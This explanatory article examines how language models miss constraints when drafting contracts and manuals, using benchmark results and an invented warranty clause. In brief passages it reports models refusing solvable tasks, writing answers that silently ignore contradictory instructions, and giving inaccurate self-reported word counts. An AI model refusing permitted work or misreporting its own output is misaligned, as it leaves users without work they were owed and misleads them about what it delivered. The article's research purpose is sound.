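# Why missed instructions matter when AI models draft legal and technical documents

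## What is a multi-constraint prompt, and what counts as failing it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Lawyers use these models to draft contract clauses and court papers, and engineers use them to draft maintenance procedures and manuals. Besides content, their prompts usually specify the layout, the length, the names of things and some of the exact words. Each requirement is a constraint, and a multi-constraint prompt is one whose answer must satisfy several constraints at once.

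Models often satisfy most of the constraints but miss one or two, in text that still reads well. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes how, as the number of conditions grows, a model skips some of them and continues with plausible text that no longer answers the task. Readers usually don't check a fluent clause against the prompt, as they would a garbled one.

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them all at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time. At each step, as Hugging Face's *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs* explains, it computes how likely each possible next token is, given everything before it, and picks one. This basic loop has no separate step for counting words or checking requirements, though some planning does happen. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a study of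 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that when the model writes verse, it comes up with possible rhymes before starting a line and then writes the line towards them.

The requirements also come from different sources and at different times. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists three sources of instructions: the company that trained the model, the developer who built a product on it, and the user. A law firm's drafting tool might have standing instructions to follow the firm's house style, and the lawyer then adds the terms of the deal. Users can add more constraints later in the conversation, and they expect the earlier ones to still apply.

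Four families of constraint matter most in legal and technical drafting.

| Family | What it fixes | In a contract | In a technical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Layout and structure | Four subclauses, (a) to (d) | Numbered steps, one action in each |
| Length | A count of words, sentences or pages | At most 150 words in the clause | At most 20 words in a step |
| Terminology | One name for one thing, at every mention | "Goods", never "Products" | "Shutoff valve", never "stop valve" |
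| Keyword | A word that must or must not appear | "Merchantability" | The signal word WARNING (a label for the seriousness of a hazard) before a step that can injure someone |

Terminology and keyword constraints look alike but fail differently. If a keyword constraint requires the word "merchantability", using it once is enough. A terminology constraint can be broken each time the document mentions the concept it covers, so a long document offers many more chances to break it.

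Researchers classify constraints in other ways. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval test, lists 25 types of instruction, mostly about keywords, counts and layout. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses six families: content, keyword, phrase, length, format and style. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) groups more than 5,000 constraints from user logs and standard language tasks into ten main categories. None of the three has a main category for terminology, so a good score on a general test is weak evidence that a model will use a term such as "Goods" consistently for forty pages.

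### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval uses what Zhou and colleagues called verifiable instructions, which a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Checking a semantic constraint, such as "keep the buyer's remedies intact", takes judgement. Researchers often use an LLM judge for this, a language model that grades another model's output. When Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, had three LLM judges grade the same answers, a model's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge.

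Programs make mistakes too, though more predictable ones. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set phrase. If the model puts the phrase in bold, a simple text match fails because of the formatting marks, and the program reports a failure that no human reader would see. They added a second, looser check that also tries the answer with the formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. This check can wrongly pass an answer that exceeds a word limit, because removing a line may bring it under the limit. If a clause may have at most 150 words, somebody has to decide whether the heading counts toward the limit.

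### A warranty disclaimer with eight constraints

Take an invented but ordinary request. A lawyer is drafting a US contract for the sale of goods. Section 9.2 already contains the seller's express warranty, under which the seller repairs or replaces defective goods, as it chooses. Section 9.3 has to exclude the implied warranties, which are promises about the goods that US sales law adds unless the contract excludes them. The best known is the warranty of merchantability, roughly a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary use. The prompt runs:

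> Draft Section 9.3 of the attached contract, disclaiming the implied warranties. Meet all of these requirements:
>
> 1. Use only the defined terms "Seller" and "Goods".
> 2. Use "shall" for duties and "may" for permissions.
> 3. Name "merchantability".
> 4. Make the disclaimer conspicuous.
> 5. Write at most 150 words.
> 6. Divide the clause into subclauses (a) to (d).
> 7. Make an exception for fraud.
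> 8. Include a correct cross-reference to Section 9.2.

A defined term is a capitalised word or phrase that the contract gives one fixed meaning. In US commercial law, text is conspicuous if it is presented so that a reasonable person ought to notice it.

A program can fully check the word limit, the four subclauses and the presence of "merchantability", and it can check the defined terms fairly well by listing the capitalised nouns. It can check the other constraints only in part. It can detect bold type, but a person has to judge whether a reasonable reader ought to notice the text. It can find the string "Section 9.2", but only someone who has read that section knows whether the reference makes sense. It can find "shall", but a reader has to decide whether the sentence states a duty. The fraud exception, which He and colleagues would class as a content constraint, belongs to none of the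 four families. Searching for the word "fraud" wouldn't verify it, because the word could appear in the clause without creating an exception.

An invented answer follows, with italics on the two breaches.

> **9.3 DISCLAIMER OF IMPLIED WARRANTIES**
>
> **(a) The warranty in Section 9.2 is the only warranty that Seller gives for the Goods.**
>
> **(b) Seller disclaims all implied warranties for the *Products*, including any implied warranty of *quality* or of fitness for a particular purpose.**
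>
> **(c) Seller shall honor the warranty in Section 9.2 and may choose between repair and replacement.**
>
> **(d) Nothing in this disclaimer limits liability for fraud.**

The clause is well under the word limit and has the required four subclauses, bold type and fraud exception. But it omits the word "merchantability", and subclause (b) uses "Products" where the contract defines "Goods". A word search would have caught both errors, but a hurried reader could miss them because "quality" sounds like plain English for merchantability and "Products" like a synonym for "Goods". The omission can leave the implied warranty of merchantability in force, and the wrong term can lead to a dispute over what the disclaimer covers.

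### Hallucinations, refusals and contradictory prompts

Much of the research literature classifies missed constraints as hallucination, meaning output that looks credible but is false or unfaithful to the input. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates factual errors from faithfulness errors, and puts departures from the user's instructions in the second group. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) build on that split in *HAD*, where they list eleven types of hallucination. These include invented names and objects, as well as output that misses a required format, length, subject or tone. The terms are not settled, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points to several overlapping schemes in current use.

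For contracts and manuals, it is more useful to define a hallucination more narrowly, as only an invented fact or citation. A reviewer can find a missed constraint by comparing the draft with the prompt, but finding a hallucination means looking up the court decision, part number or torque value in an outside source. The disclaimer above contains no invented facts or citations, so it would pass a citation check. Another draft could meet all eight constraints and still include a drafting note that cites an invented case. A cross-reference to a Section 9.7 that the contract lacks is a borderline case. It is a kind of invention, but it counts as a missed constraint because the prompt required a correct reference and a reviewer can find the error from the contract alone.

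A refusal is easier to recognize because the user can see it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for and is told "I can't help with that." The reply is unhelpful, and OpenAI marks it that way, but a user would not mistake it for contract text.

Sometimes the prompt is at fault because its instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflict as a new instruction that no answer can satisfy together with the original, such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". Conflicts in legal work can be harder to spot. Suppose the lawyer also wanted the disclaimer to quote Section 9.2 in full, and Section 9.2 was 200 words long. No draft could then stay within the 150-word limit, and the lawyer would discover this only by counting the words in Section 9.2.

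A model that notices a contradiction ought to point it out. A study by He and colleagues tested this with prompts such as one asking for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. When a prompt contained one or two conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an answer without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, raising the conflict in 45%. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Most of the commercial models could identify conflicts well when the researchers asked about them directly, so lack of ability was not the obstacle. When GPT-4o was also told to look for conflicts and ask about them, it did so on 96% of prompts with one conflict, up from 1%, but it also asked needlessly on 40% of the prompts that had none.

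A fair test must exclude contradictory prompts, or at least count them separately. Xu, Chen and colleagues kept a task in COMPLEXIF only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of up to eight attempts. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) added a separate set of 444 deliberately impossible requests, including one for a text that contains the word "telephone" but not the letter "e". No answer from any of the 15 models passed, as expected if the checker works correctly.

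### Two pass rates

Suppose a model answers $m$ requests with $k$ constraints each. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if answer $i$ satisfies constraint $j$, and 0 if it does not. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the model satisfies:

$$\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The task-level pass rate is the share of requests on which the model satisfies every constraint:

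$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

Because the second formula multiplies the constraint scores together, a single 0 makes the score for the whole answer 0. The invented disclaimer meets six of its eight constraints, so it scores 75% at the constraint level and 0 at the task level. If four drafts of the clause met eight, seven, seven and six constraints, the constraint-level rate would be 87.5% and the task-level rate 25%. Tests of real models show the same kind of gap between the two rates.

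The constraint-level rate also depends on how constraints are counted. If "shall" for duties and "may" for permissions count as two constraints instead of one, the invented disclaimer meets seven of nine, and its score rises to 78% even though its text is the same. The method of averaging also matters when requests have different numbers of constraints. If one request has both of its two constraints met and another has four of its eight met, pooling all ten constraints gives 60%, while averaging the two requests' rates, as Zhang and colleagues do, gives 75%. The task-level rate is 50% either way, and it doesn't change when a constraint is split into its parts.

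The stronger reason to judge a contract or a manual by the task-level rate is that people use the whole document. A buyer who sues over defective goods relies on the one missing word, and the seller cannot defend the clause by pointing to the six constraints it satisfied. For this reason, Vasileva treats the all-or-nothing rate as the one relevant to deployment. In her test, a 48-word answer to a prompt that asks for exactly 50 words earns a partial score of about 0.96 but still fails.

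Some constraints arguably matter more than others, and a clause of 151 words is not a serious failure. Zhang and colleagues' measure allows for this by labeling each requirement as primary or secondary. An answer that meets all the primary requirements starts at 0.5, earns up to another 0.5 for the secondary ones, and passes if the total exceeds 0.8. Suppose the disclaimer's primary constraints are the word "merchantability", conspicuousness, the fraud exception and the cross-reference, and the other four are secondary. The invented draft still fails because "merchantability" is missing. A draft whose only error was "Products" would score 0.875 and pass.

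It is doubtful that the draft should pass. Someone has to rank the constraints by importance before the draft is written, and using "Products" for "Goods" looks like a matter of style until a dispute depends on it. Unless a lawyer or an engineer has ranked the constraints carefully, the task-level rate is the safer measure.

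## How often do models miss a constraint when several apply at once?

Small error rates add up quickly when one document has to meet many requirements. Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and missing one makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. The probability that it meets all $k$ constraints is then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k$$

A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time meets ten at once in about 60% of its drafts, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. With forty constraints and a 99% rate for each, about 67% of drafts meet them all, so about one draft in three breaches at least one.

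| Chance of meeting each constraint | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints | 40 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Most defective drafts are nearly right. When a model follows each of ten constraints 95% of the time, it misses exactly one in about 32% of drafts and two or more in only 9%.

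By the same formula, a model that gets 90% of drafts fully right has to meet each constraint 98.7% of the time if there are eight of them, as in the warranty disclaimer above, and 99.7% of the time if there are forty.

These estimates assume that failures are independent, which they may not be. If a model's misses cluster in a few drafts, more drafts will meet every constraint. When a model meets each of ten constraints 95% of the time, the share of drafts with no misses could be as low as 50%, if every miss falls in a different draft, or as high as 95%, if the misses all fall in the same drafts. Independence gives 60%, which is near the bottom of that range. An estimate for real models therefore needs a measured value of $p$ and some idea of how much failures cluster.

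### A test with up to twelve constraints

Vasileva measured both in August 2026, on 15 models from eight families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each prompt asked for a short text on a given topic and set between one and twelve constraints, which a program drew from 36 types and put in random order. One sample prompt asks for an essay about renewable energy with four constraints: no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, no word longer than eight letters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind" included. The program threw out combinations that no text could satisfy, which were about 32% of draws at four constraints and 98% at twelve. Other programs checked the answers, without an LLM judge.

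Averaged over all the models, the share of individual constraints met falls smoothly as the number $k$ in the prompt rises:

$$r(k) \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

Each added constraint lowers the average share of constraints that models meet by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted a curve for this decline to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, models met about 41% of the individual constraints and satisfied all eight in 5.7% of answers. At twelve, they met 29% and satisfied all twelve in 1.4% of answers.

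In this test, $p$ falls as constraints accumulate, so the simple calculation with a fixed $p$ is too optimistic. GPT-5.5 met a single constraint 98.4% of the time. At that rate, it would meet eight together in about 88% of answers. But its rate at eight constraints was 80.2%, and $0.802^8$ is only about 17%.

| Model | Constraints met, 1 in prompt | 4 in prompt | 8 in prompt | 12 in prompt | Number at which fewer than half of answers meet every constraint |
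|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six simultaneous constraints, a limit that describes the two best models. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% of answers fully right at three constraints or fewer, and even 50% is a low standard for contract clauses. She estimates that most of the models can handle one or two constraints if 90% of answers must be fully right.

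Relative to its starting level, performance fell about twice as fast on structural constraints, such as an exact number of words or paragraphs, as on lexical ones, which concern particular words and letters. Over the whole test, models avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time and included every word on a required list 80.1% of the time. An instruction to include a keyword like "merchantability" is therefore one of the safer items in a drafting prompt, though models still left out at least one required word in about one answer in five.

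Vasileva found no significant difference in average difficulty between the constraints in shorter and longer lists, measuring difficulty by how often models met each constraint alone. Harder constraints therefore probably don't explain why success falls as constraints are added. Prompts made up of the easier constraints started at 94% success and still fell to about 1.5% at nine to twelve constraints. A constraint's position in the list also made almost no difference.

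An older experiment also controls for the writing task. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 216 tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, each with one to ten compatible instructions attached. The share of fully correct answers fell for every model as instructions were added. The decline was regular enough that a statistical model based only on the number of instructions, and fitted on prompts with up to nine, predicted the success rate at ten with an average error of about three percentage points. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now obsolete, so the absolute scores are only of historical interest.

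Vasileva's absolute scores also call for some caution. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning before the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to second when she raised the limit to 16,384, so a few low scores may mean that the model ran out of tokens. The checking programs also failed some correctly ordered lists because of an unexpected layout, and passed empty code blocks. Before the final analysis, she fixed most of the errors she found. An earlier version of her study, with 30 constraint types and 14 models, had already found a limit of five to six constraints.

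### Why 41% per constraint can still give 5.7% for all eight

Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, which underestimates Vasileva's result by a factor of about seventy.

The calculation goes wrong because 41% is an average over very different models. For example, if one model met 80% of constraints and another met 2%, their average would be 41%. The first would meet eight constraints at once in about 17% of answers and the second practically never, so together they would succeed about 8% of the time. Nearly all the successes would come from the first model, which is hidden by averaging the two rates before raising the result to the eighth power.

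With eight constraints, the models Vasileva tested had rates from 12% to 80%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging the results gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

Differences between prompts explain some of the remaining gap. Suppose a model meets easy constraints 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and gets one prompt with eight easy constraints and another with eight hard ones. Its average rate is 50%, which would imply that it meets all eight constraints only 0.4% of the time ($0.5^8$). But it meets all eight 43% of the time on the easy prompt and almost never on the hard one, for an average of about 22%. Randomly drawn prompts rarely differ this much, so the real effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

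Some answers also fail on everything at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused the task in about half of their failed cases, even though the prompt had a solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the markers meant to enclose the final answer, so the program checked their reasoning along with the answer and failed most of it. A model that fails this way misses many constraints in a few answers, and its other answers miss fewer than its average suggests.

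Vasileva's finding that failures are nearly independent is a fair description of a typical model in her test, but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro. She measured the link between pairs of constraints separately for each model, at a fixed number of constraints, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that the two always fail together. For each pair she took the median across models, and the average over 601 pairs was 0.067. Using the median hides the few models whose failures do cluster.

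The few strong links were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. The link between an exact sentence count and an acrostic formed by the sentences' first letters was 0.50, because one extra sentence breaks both. Similarly, if a prompt for a contract requires four subclauses and puts the fraud exception in subclause (d), a draft with only three subclauses breaks both requirements.

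Hardly any pairs were easier together than apart. Choosing a friendlier combination of constraints would therefore not have helped, and Vasileva concludes that only better performance on each constraint does. (She also tested several remedies, which a later section covers.)

### Constraints spread over a conversation

COMPLEXIF (Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on conversations in which users add requirements as they go. Programs check half of the test. Each of the 1,245 tasks in that half runs over four to ten user turns and introduces one to three constraints. Only the final answer is scored, and it must satisfy all the constraints.

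Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, satisfied every constraint on 48.4% of these tasks. The average was 25.1%. Models succeeded on 33.4% of the tasks that had a single constraint, but on only 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but none from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generations. The researchers ran most of the open-weight models with reasoning turned off, which lowers scores.

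A success rate of one in three on a single constraint is very low, largely because the constraints are unlike any that people follow when drafting a lease. One requires a story of 26 sentences whose first letters run from A to Z. Twelve of the 14 models never managed it in 369 attempts. In another task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right, but it followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one beginning "Sea-light", so the program marked the answer wrong.

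The relative decline in success applies to drafting better than the success rates themselves do. With three constraints, most of the models succeeded about a third as often as with one, whether their single-constraint success rate was 16% or 41%. The two Gemini models succeeded about half as often.

In COMPLEXIF, the share of individual constraints met stayed between 33% and 40% as more were added, whereas in Vasileva's test it fell. The two results may be compatible, since COMPLEXIF uses at most three constraints, while Vasileva's prompts apply up to twelve to a short text, where a rule about word length can easily make a rule about sentence length harder to follow.

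Failures also clustered more in COMPLEXIF. On tasks with three constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 met 42.3% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all three on about 8% of tasks ($0.423^3$), but it did so on 15.3%. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in every model and attribute it to some tasks being hard throughout, which makes several constraints fail together.

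Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final answer, which suggests that they had not forgotten the early ones. Xu and colleagues warn that results may differ in much longer conversations, and cite a separate test, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over conversations of 50 turns. When a lawyer returns to the same chat for weeks during a negotiation, the conversation is closer to those in SEQUOR.

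The other half of COMPLEXIF is more like a drafting brief. Its 1,471 tasks have an average of 6.8 requirements, mostly about things like tone, audience or scope, and LLM judges grade most of them. The 14 models met 90.6% of individual requirements. They met every requirement on about 65% of tasks on average, ranging from 53.0% for the weakest model to 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If failures were independent, that average would be roughly $0.906^{6.8}$, or 51%, so the $p^k$ formula seems to somewhat underestimate success on requirements of this kind.

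Models still succeeded far less often on tasks with more requirements, averaging 75.7% on tasks with one to three and 28.3% on tasks with 15 to 20. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 84.2% to 51.4%. The figures for 15 to 20 requirements are rough because they come from only 24 tasks, but a careful lawyer or engineer might write requests of about that length.

### Haven't models already solved this?

The main objection to these figures is that models do very well on IFEval, the 2023 test described in the previous section. Xu and colleagues call frontier models' scores on it near perfect, and Surge AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, puts them above 80%. Since IFEval is the standard test of instruction following, these scores might suggest that the problem is nearly solved.

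A model can score well on IFEval and still fail often on long briefs, because IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints. A model that misses 2% of constraints would fully satisfy 94% of prompts with three constraints, but only 67% of prompts with twenty.

Familiarity may also have inflated the scores. IFEval's 25 types of instruction have been public since 2023. According to Vasileva, work on a newer test, IFBench, showed that models had overfitted to those types, meaning that they had learned them better than the general skill. IFBench uses 58 new types, but models have since caught up on those too. In June 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, from xAI's Grok 4.3. COMPLEXIF takes its program-checked constraints from IFBench, yet when Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on both tests, each scored only about half to two thirds as high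 on COMPLEXIF. COMPLEXIF's conversations and larger number of constraints probably account for much of the difference.

It is fair to object that a test about avoiding the letter "e" has little to do with drafting. Surge AI makes this complaint about IFEval, which it says rewards letter-counting and formatting tricks. The complaint applies at least as strongly to Vasileva's test, whose constraints include never using a word twice and making each sentence longer than the last. Real prompts do include word limits, required words and paragraph counts, but the test's mixture is artificial, and Vasileva herself describes twelve constraints as a stress test. She says deployed systems usually have two to six broad requirements, plus unstated expectations.

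Because the constraints in these tests are peculiar, a near-perfect IFEval score is less reassuring and a 5.7% success rate is less alarming. Tests that use long lists of ordinary professional requirements would provide better evidence.

### Professional tasks and newer models

In 2026, Surge AI published ComplexConstraints, a test of how well models follow several constraints at once. Its 75 prompts are based on the daily work of people such as film producers, restaurant managers and teachers. An LLM judge grades the responses against 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt.

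In one prompt, four crew members on a film shoot have tested positive for COVID. The model has to write a memo of two or three paragraphs with the most important information first, list the contacts who meet a set definition of exposure, rearrange the shooting schedule, and write a formal letter to the company that insures the film's completion. The memo must not name the sick crew members, and the new schedule must respect union rules on rest. The prompt has 33 criteria. Another prompt asks for office equipment for six people on a total budget of £3,000, with a cap of £500 per person for everyone except the boss.

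Constraints in legal and technical documents depend on one another in ways that the random combinations in Vasileva's test do not. Many apply only under a condition. For example, a notice period in a contract may apply only if the buyer is a consumer. Many others go unstated because any competent professional would know them. An engineer writing a maintenance procedure may not think to write that the power must be off before step one.

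At release, the top models scored under 40%. Nanonets' *Complex Constraints* reproduces the ranking as of 3 June 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 40.4%, GPT-5.5 at 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 33.6%. The best score then nearly doubled in under six months. Surge AI listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.2% in November 2026, and later that month the rankings published alongside its *DAYJOB*, a set of tests of professional work, had Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%.

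If these scores are the share of prompts on which a model met every criterion, as Nanonets labels them, a fairly small improvement per criterion could produce that jump. With 21 independent criteria, a model that meets each one about 95.8% of the time would meet all of them on 40.4% of prompts, and raising the rate per criterion to about 98.6% would bring that to 73.7%. The miss rate per criterion would have fallen from roughly one in 24 to one in 70. Because the rates for each criterion multiply, long briefs are hard for a mediocre model, but scores on them rise quickly as the model meets each constraint more reliably.

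The comparison may not be fully reliable. Surge AI does not explain on its rankings page how it computes the score, or say whether its grading changed between June and November. Nanonets calls the figure a task pass rate in one place, but elsewhere says it is based on the fraction of criteria met. Using an LLM judge can also inflate scores. On prompts with five instructions, Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, passed 81.5% of answers as fully correct, while a program passed 57.4%. Newer judges are presumably better, but those in COMPLEXIF still disagreed, as noted earlier.

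Even if the November scores are accurate, models miss something in about one professional request in four. Longer sets of rules remain harder to follow. HANDBOOK.md, another Surge AI test, requires a model to carry out office tasks while following a company handbook of about 100 pages. This is similar to drafting under a firm's style guide or a manufacturer's documentation standard. The best score in late November 2026 was 52.3%, shared by Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

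## Why do models drop some requirements and keep others?

Models miss some kinds of constraint much more often than others. As the previous section noted, Vasileva found that performance fell about twice as fast on structural constraints as on lexical ones. A structural constraint may require the model to keep a running count to reach an exact length, or to maintain a layout through the final line, while a lexical one may require it to use a fixed term instead of a synonym at every mention.

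Researchers have measured these failures much better than they have explained them. Most of the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. The ranking of constraints from easy to hard may stay accurate for longer than the scores.

### Exact lengths and upper limits

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, gave 26 models 360 writing tasks, such as answering a question or summarizing a long text. They set each task at ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and asked for text "equal to", "at most" or "at least" that length. For exact targets, the score depends on $d$, the difference between actual and requested length as a fraction of the requested length:

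$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & \text{if the text is too short } (d<0)\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the target is 150 words, a 135-word text scores about 61 and a 165-word text scores about 82. The test penalizes texts more for being too short than for being too long because users can cut extra words.

| Model | Average deviation from an exact target | Score, "equal to" | Score, "at most" | Score, "at least" |
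|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 13% | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Of the 26 models, 23 scored below 60 on exact length targets, but 19 scored above 90 on upper limits. A model can meet an upper limit without counting if it writes something short, so the 150-word limit in the warranty prompt is the easier kind.

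Models found long word-count targets much harder to meet than short ones. When asked for an exact length, o3-mini scored above 80 for targets up to 128 words, but no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, models stopped early or refused the task in more than 10% of cases on average. Most models also did worse when the prompt included a longer source text, which is a concern for anyone who attaches a whole contract and asks for one clause.

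The usual explanation is that models have no reliable count of what they have written. Zhang and colleagues had the LIFEBench models report their own word counts. When the target was short, the models typically wrote too much and reported fewer words than they had written. When it was long, they typically wrote too little and reported more words than they had written. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number regardless of how much it had written. A note reading "Word count: 148" under a draft is therefore poor evidence that the draft has 148 words.

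Models struggle to count words even in a single sentence. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested 11 models without letting them work through the count in writing. On average, they counted ten-word sentences correctly less than 20% of the time. However, the prompt asked for the number of "tokens", which may have caused some of the errors.

Models have trouble tracking length, perhaps partly because they write in tokens, and a word like "merchantability" can take several. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight models to estimate the length of their own summaries. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer, and Llama 3.1 8B was worse at counting tokens than at counting words.

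The same researchers then supplied the missing count with a program that paused the model after each sentence and inserted the number of words so far. With no retraining, the share of Qwen3-8B's summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and an LLM judge rated their quality almost the same. This is better evidence than the self-reports, because the researchers added the count and saw the lengths improve.

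Models that reason before answering can check some of their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote a draft in its reasoning, counted the words and revised it. In LIFEBench, this helped a little with short texts but failed with long ones.

### Required words, fixed terms and forbidden words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which models write a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. The words came from US company filings, and a program checked each report for them. With ten words, all 20 models included at least 92% of them. With 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro still included 98%, while GPT-4o included 49%. With 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 68.9%, and GPT-4o fell to 15.4%.

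When given 500 required keywords, models may have omitted some for lack of room. OpenAI's o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to be a keyword. Few drafting prompts list nearly that many required words, and the results for ten keywords are fairly reassuring.

IFScale also separates omitted words from altered ones, such as "accountable" where the prompt required "accountability". With 100 keywords, Claude Opus 4 omitted 1.7 words for each one it altered. With 500, it omitted 5.8 for each one, and Llama 4 Scout omitted 35. Altered words therefore make up a larger share of the errors on shorter lists. They are also easy to overlook there. For example, a disclaimer that says "merchantable" looks as if it deals with merchantability. The test counts a synonym like "quality" as an omission, so its results can't be used to work out how often models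 substituted synonyms.

Most models' reports stayed coherent even as they missed more keywords, according to an LLM judge.

Fixed terms are harder to study, but translation offers a close parallel, because clients often give translators a glossary of preferred terms. On one set of texts in *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), translation systems used the preferred term 70–74% of the time without a glossary and 78–90% with one, so they still missed at least one term in ten. The systems evidently could already produce many of the terms, but used other words unless the glossary specified the preferred ones.

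Models may drop some requirements partly because they conflict with good style. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a Polish glossary that gives "boot lid" and "trunk lid" the same translation. The translation of a sentence that mentions both must repeat the Polish term, which an editor would smooth out, and the smoother version also scored higher on an automatic measure of translation quality. If training rewards text that reads well, it could push models toward varied wording in contracts too, although nobody has tested this directly. High accuracy is still possible, since the same paper lists a system built on o3 that scored 99.1% for terminology in the previous year's competition.

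A rule to use only "Goods" is also a ban on "Products", "Items" and "Merchandise". Vasileva's models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time, but the rate depends heavily on how natural the forbidden word would be. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 questions with one-word answers and forbade the expected word, as in asking for the capital of France without "Paris". If $P_0$ is the probability that the model would have given that word without the ban, the chance that it broke the ban was roughly

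$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.95-2.76P_0}}$$

When told not to use a particular word, the model still used it in about 5% of answers where the word was an unlikely choice and in 44% where it was the obvious one. In 27% of the failures, naming the forbidden word in the instruction made the model more likely to use it.

Rana also looked inside the model and found that successful and failed answers diverged only in the last six of its 28 layers (the successive stages of computation that produce each token). In the failures, the instruction had too little effect in those layers to suppress the forbidden word. When Rana replaced the late layers' activity with activity from a run without the ban, the word's probability changed, which is causal evidence that these layers carry the instruction's effect. However, this evidence comes from one small model giving one-word answers.

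Reasoning seems to help models avoid forbidden words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 72% of the cards without reasoning and on 97% with it. With reasoning on, every remaining violation was a related form of a forbidden word, not the exact word on the card.

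### Format during a demanding task

A drafting prompt requires the model to decide what a clause should say while keeping to the layout. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this to prospective memory, the psychologists' term for remembering to do something later while busy with something else. The experiment used 90 IFEval prompts, each with a formatting instruction, and added a second task, such as a trivia question, one to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarize. Programs checked the formatting.

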